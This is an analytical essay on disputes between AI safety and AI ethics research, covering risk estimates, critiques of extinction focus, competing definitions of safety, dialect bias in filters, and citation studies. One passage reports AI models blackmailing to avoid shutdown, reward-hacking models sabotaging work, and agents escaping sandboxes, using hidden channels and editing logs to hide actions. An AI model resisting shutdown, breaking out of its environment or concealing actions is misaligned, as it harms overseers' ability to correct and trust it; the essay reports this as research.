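The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used the same approach for AI. He broke the path to a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, such as people having strong incentives to build AI systems that plan and act, and these systems gaining power that people cannot take back. He assigned each step a probability and multiplied them to get about 5 per cent, an estimate he later raised to more than 10 per cent. Unlike the reactor engineers, Carlsmith had no failure records and had to rely on judgement for every term. Critics can use his breakdown to find the step they dispute, but the result is not a measurement of the risk.

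Asking many experts has a similar limit, because a survey still records opinions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also had its experts rate the severity and likelihood of the risks they knew about. Over-reliance on AI and unsafe use of AI ranked twentieth by severity but eighth among the experts' top concerns. A structured survey can reveal such differences between what worries people and what specialists consider severe.

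Experiments on existing models, most of them newer than Mitchell's remark, now provide a different kind of evidence. They have identified a cause of harmful behaviour that researchers can manipulate and a remedy they can test. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson et al., 2026) reviews several of these studies. In one set of tests from 2025, models received information that they would be shut down, and some used blackmail to try to prevent it. In a 2026 experiment, researchers shifted a model's internal activity in a direction associated with desperation, and its rate of blackmail rose from 22 to 72 per cent. In another 2025 study, models that learned to cheat on their training tasks went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious people. Telling a model that the cheating was acceptable removed these wider effects, even when it still learned to cheat.

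Misbehaviour has also occurred outside planned experiments. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, describes a 2026 incident in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026). About 1,200 AI agents, each in a supposedly sealed environment, had to score as high as possible on a benchmark. They built a hidden message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, broke out onto the internet to look for helpful information, and edited their logs to hide what they had done.

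This evidence refutes the claim that researchers have nothing to study, but it doesn't give a probability of extinction. A model that blackmails a fictional manager is far from being able to defeat a government. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds a general point from risk management, that the larger a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be to justify investigation. That rule doesn't justify believing the harm will happen. Alfred Nordmann's warning about nanotechnology, that an "if" can quietly turn into a "when", applies equally to AI.

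### TESCREAL and the argument from origins

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in 2024 that concern about superintelligence comes from a group of related ideologies, which they named the TESCREAL bundle. As Silva explains, the letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Several of these movements hope to improve people through technology or to create minds superior to ours, and longtermism gives great weight to people who may live in the distant future. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to the eugenics movement and say it inherited that movement's ideas about IQ. They also see a religious pattern in the belief that the same technology could bring either paradise or apocalypse. They say that fear of a dangerous superintelligence leads believers to try to build one first.

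Silva goes further and argues that AI safety research leaves out racism because of these roots. In Silva's view, people who inherited a ranking of human minds also inherited a habit of treating some people's suffering as minor.

The usual objection is that a claim's origins do not determine whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed the mathematics of correlation, and both promoted eugenics. Researchers now use correlation to detect racial discrimination, and it works just as well for that purpose. Fear of AI also has more mixed origins than the acronym suggests. Norbert Wiener described the problem of badly chosen objectives in 1960, decades before effective altruism existed, and many of the people now running experiments on misbehaving models came from ordinary machine learning.

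Knowing where an idea came from can still help critics find possible errors. If researchers took from IQ testing the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could increase without limit, critics should examine that idea. They would have to show that it is wrong, or that the argument for catastrophe depends on it. An AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe without being generally superhuman, so that danger would remain even if intelligence were not a single quantity.

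Gebru has also questioned the motives of living people, asking at a conference in June 2023 why anyone should trust those who invest heavily in AI, praise its potential and then warn that it may destroy us. This is a fair reason to check what they say, but such warnings do not always serve a commercial interest, and people who focus on other problems can have commercial interests too. Hinton left Google so that he could speak about AI's dangers without having to consider the effect on the company. Clegg, who wanted attention on current problems, worked for a company that was developing large models. Swoboda and colleagues also mention a complaint by whistleblowers that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that profited from such warnings would have little reason to do this.

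### If extinction makes everything else moot

When asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance, the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter" (quoted in Silva). When *Rolling Stone* asked Hinton about the language-model risks that Gebru had described in a paper, he called the prospect of machines replacing humans as the most intelligent beings "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

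Hinton and Tegmark made different claims. Hinton compared the size of two threats, and a person can agree with him and still want research on both. Tegmark's remark, taken literally, implies that all other harms are irrelevant, but that holds only if extinction happens, and until then surveillance harms the people under it. The same reasoning would put nuclear war or an engineered pandemic ahead of every other problem, so it isn't by itself a reason to choose AI.

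A better version of the argument uses expected harm, the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, not counting future generations, so a small probability can matter a great deal. But funders also need to know how much the research would lower that probability. A programme that cut the risk by a hundredth would save 80,000 lives on average. Nobody has measured either the risk or the effect of research on it. An audit of a biased system deals with a smaller harm, but the harm is certain and people often know how to reduce it.

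Some critics think special research on extinction is unnecessary because ordinary precautions would be enough. In one version of this argument, AI becomes dangerous only through human failings such as carelessness, greed and believing the hype, so better regulation and more careful design would also deal with catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues agree that these measures would prevent many serious harms, but reply that someone has to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most.

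The other argument is that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous machine. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent and tamperproof computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off (he has since expressed concern about existential risk from malicious use). Swoboda and colleagues think people have a better chance of stopping such a machine before it exists than afterwards, because a superintelligence could deceive and manipulate those trying to stop it. The agents that edited their own logs in 2026 were far from superintelligent, but they already cast doubt on Schmidt's confidence that people would notice the danger.

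Another objection concerns who bears the harm. Silva argues that calculations about humanity as a whole make the suffering of Black people look too small to count as a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* raises a related objection on behalf of poorer countries, where disinformation has already done damage, as in Kenya. It quotes one of its own authors, who accuses wealthy groups of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". Extinction would kill people in Kenya too, so this objection does not make extinction less important. But it does show that delay hurts the people whom a faulty system already harms, and usually not the people who recommend waiting.

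*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social damage done by existing systems could make other existential risks worse. A society that cannot agree on facts, for example, may handle a pandemic badly. The paper proposes mechanisms but leaves estimating their size to later research. If they are strong, some work on present harm would also reduce the chance of extinction, and it would make little sense to rank work on extinction strictly above or below work on present harm.

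### Whether ethics research gives engineers anything to fix

Roytburg and Miller describe, but do not endorse, an objection to AI ethics that they call the "Scoping Argument". According to this objection, ethics researchers often criticise whole social systems, and an engineer cannot easily turn a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" into a change in a model's design or training. Nobody can check whether a model meets such a goal if it cannot be specified.

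Some ethics research has nonetheless led directly to fixes. Joy Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 audit of three companies' face-analysis systems found error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji retested the systems, all three companies had released new versions that made fewer errors on darker-skinned women.

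The health-care algorithm that Silva cites is an even clearer case. It was supposed to find patients who needed extra care, but it predicted how much patients would cost. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm rated the Black patients as healthier. Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues calculated in 2019 that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They worked with the manufacturer on a different prediction target, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent. By the definition in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", this was an accident caused by a badly chosen objective.

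Researchers can even partly measure whose values a model expresses. For *Measuring the Machine*, Rebecca Johnson built a benchmark that compares the spread of a model's answers with the answers people in different countries gave to the World Values Survey. It averages over several wordings of each question because small changes in wording altered the results. On a question about having gay neighbours, an older Google model's answers were closest to those of respondents in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of respondents in the Netherlands.

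Researchers can study effects on users as well. *Studying People to Study AI* calls harms such as loss of skill and emotional over-reliance "emergent, but not hypothetical". It also reports that randomised trials of how AI design affects people's beliefs and performance are becoming more common.

The objection still has some force, because measuring a disparity does not repair it. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that language models showed covert prejudice against speakers of African American English, and that training on human feedback hid the problem without removing it. Johnson's benchmark can measure how far a model is from each country, but it cannot settle which country the model should resemble. That is a political choice, and safety researchers face it too whenever they try to align a model with "human values". Some ethical problems also have remedies outside engineering,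 such as a city banning its police from using face recognition.

### Suleyman's objection to protecting model welfare

Another argument against studying a subject is that raising it might do harm. Suleyman makes this argument about model welfare, the idea that AI systems may have interests people should protect. In October 2026 Anthropic banned sustained and needless cruelty towards its Claude models. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), Suleyman called such protection "very dangerous", saying that a model that learns in training that its developer will look after its feelings will be extremely difficult to control. He had already argued in September that Anthropic trains Claude on a document describing its moral status as uncertain, so Claude's expressions of uncertainty are not evidence of anything. This is a good reason to distrust what Claude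 says about itself, but it does not affect studies that use other evidence. Jhaveri and colleagues argue that states resembling welfare matter for control whether or not a model feels anything. When they repeatedly rejected the answers of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, it showed more signs of frustration and broke more rules, and further training reduced both effects. Robert Long, who founded the research group Eleos AI, made a moral argument, telling 80,000 Hours that humans are especially bad at caring about unfamiliar minds when they can make money by not caring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes errors in either direction as harmful and cites the philosopher Jonathan Birch's advice to take precautions in proportion to the probability. Crane (2026), in *Could 'real existing AI' be sentient?*, rejects Birch's reasons for taking future AI sentience seriously. That objection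 is about whether the claim is true, so it would stand even if Suleyman were wrong about control. A developer could test Suleyman's prediction by training two copies of a model, only one of them on the passages about welfare, and comparing how they react to a shutdown.

### Truth, priority and standing

Most of these arguments do not address whether the risk is real. The charge of speculation comes closest, but a risk can be real even if there is no good method for proving it. Several of the others concern what people should work on first, or whether they should work on the risk at all. The argument from origins mainly concerns who deserves a hearing.

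| Argument | What it bears on | Evidence that would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Priority | Budgets or laws that moved from present harm to extinction |
| Speculation | Truth, in part | Repeated failure of experiments and forecasts to tell researchers anything |
| Origins and motives | Standing, unless it exposes a false premise | Proof that the case for the risk needs an idea that is wrong |
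| Extinction makes the rest moot | Priority | A credible probability, and signs that research lowers it |
| Intractability | Priority | Audits that rarely lead to repairs or new rules |
| Harm from raising the subject | Priority | Models that resist control more after training about their welfare |

Arguments about standing have some value. Listeners cannot check a personal judgement about extinction from Tegmark or Hinton for themselves, so they may reasonably ask about the speaker's record and interests. Those questions matter much less for the blackmail tests or the audit of face-analysis systems, because other researchers can repeat that work.

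## How definitions of AI safety include and exclude harms

If a funder invites proposals on "AI safety" and takes the term to mean catastrophic risk, a proposal on algorithmic bias falls outside the call. The funder doesn't have to argue that bias research is a poor use of money, a claim others could dispute. Congress dropped the study of molecular manufacturing in much the same way in 2003, by rewording one clause. The choice of definition also affects how many papers count as safety research, and lawmakers and companies later turn definitions into lists of risks.

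### A broad definition and two habits that contradict it

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They expect that many safety researchers would agree if asked, but argue that the field often uses a narrower definition in practice.

Some definitions restrict AI safety to catastrophic risk from future systems. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, first lists accidents, misuse and "other harmful consequences", then names existential risk as the field's particular concern. In a 2021 research agenda, researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined their aim as making the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". A reader could easily conclude from these definitions that bias and loss of privacy are side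 issues, although neither gives a reason to think they matter less.

The other habit is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, in which engineers look for hazards in systems such as reactors and aircraft, estimate how likely each one is, and work to reduce the risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object only to requiring these methods for work to count as AI safety. That requirement would exclude Bostrom's theoretical arguments about superintelligence, Carlsmith's attempt to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and proposals to license large models. Their evidence for both habits is mostly quotations, which show that the habits exist but not how common they are.

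They then ask which definition best explains what safety research has in common, and which would do most to reduce harm. On the first question, they point out that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because the training text contained both. Treating the two as separate subjects hides this shared cause. Most technical safety research also uses existing models, so a definition that mentions only future catastrophe describes it poorly.

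Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The second does the same but counts only catastrophic risks, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. The two restricted communities would pass over some useful work. The catastrophic definition would also let people who already accept it act as gatekeepers. If two papers reported similar experiments on a current model, but only one added that the results should carry over to more powerful systems, only that paper would count as safety research. People who already accept the catastrophic definition are the most likely to add that claim.

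The argument from common causes is stronger than the comparison of communities. The unrestricted community wins that comparison almost by construction, because it ranks projects by how much harm they will prevent, which is also what the comparison measures. Real funders can't observe this in advance, and a small funder may do better by sticking to a subject it understands. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the worry that catastrophic risk would lose out. They write that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if work on it prevented the most harm. They suspect it would not come first, but offer no estimate.

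They recommend that the two kinds of research share conferences and journals, that AI companies not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that safety funders accept projects that never mention catastrophe.

### The case for a narrow term

Eliezer Yudkowsky told the journalist Reed Albergotti that he wants one name for the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for making banks' systems lend fairly, because "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". Albergotti (2024) agreed in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, comparing a broad definition of AI safety to a broader remit for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US agency that protects workers from physical harm. He argued that if the agency also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off staff and cut carbon emissions, it could not do all of this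 well.

The comparison supports focus, but the real agency can leave out discrimination because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission handles it. A narrow scope does little harm when somebody else covers the rest. Different problems also need different skills, since testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon takes knowledge of biology, and auditing loans takes knowledge of lending. This is a good reason to have specialists, but it doesn't clearly justify keeping them at separate conferences.

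A word that covers everything tells readers very little. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Albergotti that people worried about deepfakes should simply talk about deepfakes. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) borrow the term "concept creep" from psychology, where it means the gradual widening of words connected with harm. This widening can draw attention to neglected suffering, but it can also make severe cases seem trivial. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the widening of "safety" has been good or bad overall.

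Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that the term "safety case" has lost its engineering meaning. To an engineer, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. AI companies have used the term for claims that a general-purpose model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without specifying a setting or an agreed level of risk. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism". They work at the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, but anyone can check that these details are missing. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, adds that the focus on extinction sidelines the engineers who are already repairing today's unreliable systems, so the extinction and engineering definitions of safety, both narrow, compete with each other.

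People on both sides also claim that their meaning came first, though that wouldn't show which definition is more useful. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that AI safety had always been broad and that Britain's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it. Albergotti wrote that a small group of people worried about catastrophe had used the term for most of the previous decade. Fearnley and Habli start from an older tradition, in which a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment. Both systemic injustice and existential risk are additions to that definition.

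Defining AI safety also raised a political worry. In March 2024 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the White House, discussed the term's scope, and one attendee feared that conservatives would come to see AI safety as "woke AI". The committee still chose a broad definition, declaring in its *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) that "AI safety is expansive" and covers known discrimination as well as possible chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

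In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". *Alignment and safety part one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the association of "safety" with racial and gender bias made the word easier for the Trump administration to attack. Khlaaf and Myers West instead blame speculative talk about alignment, which they argue had separated "safety" from the engineering that keeps power stations running. Neither source gives evidence that would rule out the other's explanation, and a government opposed to regulation might have attacked the word whatever it covered.

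### One word in two documents

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, argues that "AI safety" is a boundary object, and compares two American documents. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published as non-binding guidance in 2022, treats safety as preventing unintended harm in normal use. It counts discrimination as a harm and recommends independent audits. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, focused on models that might cause mass casualties or very large financial losses. A hiring system that turned away qualified women could fail the Blueprint without raising any concern under SB 1047. Wang also notes that a model that followed the Blueprint could still cause the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

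The shared word "safety" helped people with different concerns cooperate. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI covered civil rights, job losses and biosecurity, and Wang reads it as the product of several communities, each with its own idea of safety.

Not every vague word is a boundary object. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) notes that Susan Leigh Star, who helped create the concept, worried that people were applying it to anything open to interpretation. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026), which is about psychological terms in AI governance, describes a "counterfeit boundary object", which each group believes the other understands in the same way, whereas groups that share a real boundary object know that they interpret it differently.

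People seem to have disputed the meaning of "AI safety" openly, but they can also misunderstand each other without noticing. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) reports that Vice President Kamala Harris called for attention to the "full spectrum of AI risk" in a speech timed for Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. She asked whether a woman would find it existential when her abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical misunderstanding that is harder to notice. Academics ask for "AI safety" rules, assuming these will cover defence against attackers, but policymakers who are used to treating safety and security as separate subjects write rules that leave the attackers out.

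### Safety, security and who does the work

In many industries, safety means preventing accidents and security means stopping people who intend harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) explain the difference in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* with the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and the receiver can repeat the calculation to see whether noise has changed anything. But an attacker can alter the message and calculate a new checksum. To detect this, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key, and help from someone who understands cryptography.

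Safety and security researchers also treat probability differently. A safety researcher may reasonably call a fault rare if it occurs by accident once in a million uses. But Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker who learns how to trigger the fault can make it happen every time. Security researchers therefore look for the worst case, whereas safety researchers can often rely on average rates.

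Classifying a problem as security rather than safety can change who gets paid to study it. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries. Researchers could apply to study how a self-driving car misreads a road sign in fog, but not how a vandal could make the car misread it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the US military's research funder, had a programme for defences against such attacks.

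Researchers draw the line between AI safety and AI security in different places. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts preventing malicious use as part of safety. Lin and colleagues sort problems by intent. Qi and colleagues also consider what needs protecting, which is the outside world for safety and the AI system itself for security. Suppose someone tricks a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb. Critics of research on such tricks say the instructions are too crude to be dangerous, so there is little harm to prevent. A security researcher can reply that a safeguard has failed, however crude the instructions are.

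Bias is usually classed as a safety issue rather than a security issue because it can occur without anyone intending it. In February 2025, when the American and British governments were starting to present AI safety mainly as a security issue, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) warned that a narrower approach might leave bias out. An institute that worked only on security could stop studying bias without ever deciding that it was unimportant.

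### A filter that misreads a dialect

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) measured how often safety filters for image generators wrongly flag harmless prompts in different English dialects. One open-source filter flagged 15.6 per cent of harmless prompts in standard American English and 32.4 per cent of the same prompts in African American English, though it flagged Jamaican English less often than standard English. Random typos that altered the prompts to a similar degree did not explain the difference for African American English. The prompts were machine translations, so the rates for real speakers may differ. OpenAI's moderation service instead missed slightly more harmful prompts when they were in African American English.

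Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that wrongful blocking and missed harm both occur because filters judge the words in a message and not what the message does. Researchers usually study the first as a fairness problem and the second as a robustness problem.

| Definition | Blocking harmless messages | Missing harmful messages |
|---|---|---|
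| Broad | Included | Included |
| Catastrophic risk | Excluded | Included only if the messages could help cause mass harm |
| Safety engineering, in the traditional sense | Included where a block could lead to injury or damage | Included where a miss could lead to injury or damage |

Under the broad definition, the same researchers would be responsible for both errors, which is useful because a less sensitive filter blocks fewer harmless messages but also lets through more abuse, including abuse aimed at speakers of the dialect. The project would still have to compete for money with research on weapons, and might lose. In its favour, the problem has a known remedy. Kim and colleagues reduced the disparity by giving each dialect equal weight in training.

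Under a catastrophic-risk definition, wrongful blocking falls to fairness researchers. They have their own conferences and have studied the problem since at least 2019, so the exclusion may not harm the research. But within a company, a team responsible only for dangerous requests could tighten the filter and block more harmless messages without noticing. A researcher who wanted safety funding could also present a project on wrongful blocking as a study of whether people can get dangerous requests past a model by writing in dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two small open models refused less often when the instructions were in dialect. If people exploited this on purpose, Lin and colleagues would call it a security problem.

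A safety engineer would first ask what a chatbot is for and how much risk is tolerable. If a hospital's chatbot blocks a message about chest pain, the patient may die, whereas blocking a request for help with a poem injures nobody. The engineer would treat the hospital's filter as a safety issue and ask someone to set a maximum rate of wrongful blocks, but might leave out an identical filter in a writing app. The engineering definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini criticise depends on the methods used, so measuring the filter's error rates and retraining it could count as AI safety work in both places.

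Engineering methods alone can't always establish what counts as an error. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), one model wrongly classed 13 harmless statements about Black people as hateful, eight of which contained reclaimed slurs. Whether a filter should allow such words depends on how people use and hear them. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which people were less likely to label a tweet offensive when they knew its probable dialect. Researchers need to study people to settle such questions, but an expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* thought the AI safety community had not yet accepted such studies as a necessary part of evaluation.

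Even the broad definition excludes some of what a user might want when the filter blocks their message. Harding and Kirk-Giannini place questions of legitimate power, and of justice for people AI has already harmed, largely outside AI safety, because work on them does not mainly aim to reduce harm. The user may want to know why the filter blocked the message and how to appeal, and retraining the filter would not provide an explanation or a way to appeal.

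## What published papers show about the division

Quotations from prominent people show that safety and ethics researchers sometimes dismiss each other's subjects, but they do not show how most researchers behave. Three teams have studied this using thousands of papers. Two of the teams want closer ties between the fields and the third argues that AI safety neglects harm to Black people, so none is neutral. Their counts are still useful because all three describe their methods in enough detail for readers to work out what the counts exclude.

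### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers that appeared between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, most of them on machine learning or language processing. They chose 114 keywords for safety, such as "reward hacking", and 102 for ethics, such as "algorithmic bias", and kept the papers that matched at least one. In a trial on 225 papers, the keywords caught most of the relevant ones but let through many irrelevant ones, so they then used a language model to check whether safety or ethics was each paper's main topic, which left 6,442 papers. They released their results in December 2025 and published them the following July in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a new organisation that covers both fields.

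In the co-authorship network, each point is an author and a tie joins two authors who have written a paper together. Excluding authors with only one paper left 4,564 people. The main measure was homophily, the share of ties that join two people from the same group.

Homophily here is the share of co-authorship ties that stay within a group. In a small invented network, A, B and C study safety, and each has written a paper with the other two. D, E and F study ethics; D has written with E, and E with F. C and D have also written a paper together. Five of the six ties stay within a group, so the network's homophily is 83 per cent. Of the four ties involving a safety researcher, three stay within safety, or 75 per cent. For ethics the figure is two out of three, or 67 per cent. Both are lower than the overall figure because the tie between C and D counts against each group, but only once in the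 total.

The real network has almost the same proportions. Roytburg and Miller found 83.1 per cent homophily overall, 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics.

Whether 83 per cent is high depends on what chance would produce. Shuffling the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors, while keeping all the ties, is one way to find out. In the invented network, shuffling puts 40 per cent of ties within a group on average, but two of the twenty possible arrangements still give 83 per cent, so six people are too few to rule out chance. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels of their much larger network 1,000 times. They also tried a second comparison, or null model, in which each author kept the same number of ties but to random people. Homophily as high as in the real network almost never appeared in either comparison.

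The labels are a problem, however. The paper counts an author as purely safety or purely ethics only if all the keywords in that author's papers come from one list. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have written a paper together, because the joint paper would belong to both their records and make at least one of them mixed. Yet the network has ties between the two groups, so some of the people in it must have mixed records, as half of the authors with two or more papers do. Roytburg and Miller do not say how they assigned these people to a group. Their statement that four out of five collaborations join authors "exclusively focused" on one field therefore can't be right as it stands.

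The method also produces some homophily by itself. Roytburg and Miller label researchers by their papers, including coauthored ones, so two people who have published only as a pair will always get the same label, whatever they think of the other field. Shuffling the labels breaks this link, so the shuffled networks look more mixed than a fair comparison would. A better test would compare coauthors using labels based only on papers they did not write together.

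Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on very few people. In the invented network, C and D are the only link, and if C left, no chain of co-authors would connect safety researchers to ethics researchers. In the real network, the 1 per cent of authors with the most ties lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the two communities. The figure is still 52.9 per cent when the labels are shuffled, so most of the concentration has little to do with safety and ethics and arises because a few people in AI have a great many co-authors. Removing well-connected authors did increase the separation, with homophily rising to 85.8 per cent without the top 100 and 90.7 per cent without the top 400.

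The distance between the groups is modest. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled. But only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics were connected, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. The network is good evidence that people tend to write with others in their own field. It is weaker evidence that the two communities are isolated, and it can't show whether their members read one another's work.

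### More silence than attack

Researchers could avoid writing together and still argue in print. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted 3,555 papers by how they treat the other field. Half came from the two main ethics conferences, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), and included everything those had published since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so the other half combined an existing collection, from the review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), with papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and other sources, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. (A preprint is a paper that its authors post online before peer review.)

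A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The first, engagement, measures how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions. A paper that never addresses the other field gets 1, and one that is mainly about the relationship between the fields gets 4. The second, integration, measures how far the paper brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated 3 and 4 as high and sorted the papers into four groups by whether they were high or low on each score. They left out 19 papers that had no full text online.

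| Group | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Disengaged papers made up 95.4 per cent of the total. Of the ethics papers, 75 per cent never mentioned the other field, as did 60 per cent of the safety papers, and most of the rest mentioned it only in passing.

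Open attacks were rare, and about 26 of the 32 came from the ethics side. In one, Deborah Raji and colleagues argued in 2022 that fears of losing control of AI assume a competence that deployed systems often lack. The imbalance may partly reflect what each field publishes, since ethics conferences accept critical essays and many of the safety papers report experiments. Even the 163 papers outside the disengaged group seldom disputed a risk or remedy. A second language model recorded 1,254 positions that these papers took on particular risks and remedies, and only about 17 were disputes.

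Researchers who leave a risk out of a paper usually don't argue for the omission. People concerned about that risk then have no objections to answer, whereas Eric Drexler could respond to the ones in Richard Smalley's letters.

Researchers who don't discuss the other field aren't always trying to exclude it, though. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores don't measure whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on a faster way to calculate a fairness measure would count as disengaged even if its author had never thought about AI safety. So would an ethics paper on training models with human feedback, a technique that safety researchers also study, because the language model was instructed not to count a shared topic as engagement. Papers in most sciences ignore neighbouring fields, and nobody can tell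 whether 95.4 per cent is unusual without a comparison, such as how often papers on computer vision discuss research on language.

The scores are also less certain for the small groups than for the large one. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers by hand and at first agreed with the model only moderately, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They then read the model's reasons and changed their scores where they were convinced, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62 but made the check less independent. Their sample included only 100 papers that the model had classified as disengaged. If one in a hundred of all the papers classified that way were misclassified, about 34 more would belong in the smaller groups. That would hardly change the 95.4 per cent, but it would be as many papers as the whole confrontational group.

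Values were the most common subject in papers that engaged with the other field. About 31 per cent of both the bridging and the confrontational papers dealt with moral reasoning in AI, compared with 10 per cent of disengaged papers. One bridging approach uses a safety technique such as reward modelling, which trains a system on human preferences, to examine whose preferences the system should follow. Confrontational papers question whether anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target. No bridging or confrontational paper dealt with making models robust against attack, which a fifth of disengaged papers covered.

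### What safety papers study, and on what evidence

Silva and Serena Oduro asked what each field accepts as evidence and whose harm it mentions. They collected 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to classify each paper as ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning, based on its title and abstract. A second round with longer instructions removed papers for which safety or ethics was only a side issue, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

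The conferences accepted 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5 per cent of all accepted papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). Most of the growth came after 2023, and the number more than tripled in 2024. In 2025 safety passed ethics, which had 1,213 papers.

Counts of accepted papers offer a small test of the claim that work on catastrophic risk takes resources from work on present harms, because conference space is limited. The share of ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent throughout, so safety did not grow by displacing ethics overall. But at the machine-learning and language conferences alone, the ethics share fell to 4.2 per cent, so some displacement may have happened there. Paper counts also don't measure grants or jobs.

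The two fields use very different kinds of evidence. A paper can use several kinds, so the columns do not add up to 100.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics, such as benchmark scores | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
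| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The sorting rules explain part of this contrast, because they count attacks on language models and general research on how models work internally as safety research. The rows on people, deployed systems and audits are more informative, since the definition of safety does not exclude such evidence. The contrast in those rows is not entirely one-sided, because ethics researchers also rely mainly on automated metrics, and only about a tenth of their papers study people. Safety researchers have some reason to examine models directly, since the disasters that concern them have not happened and there are no victims to study. But finding out whether a refusal or a warning protects a user requires evidence about people as well as benchmarks.

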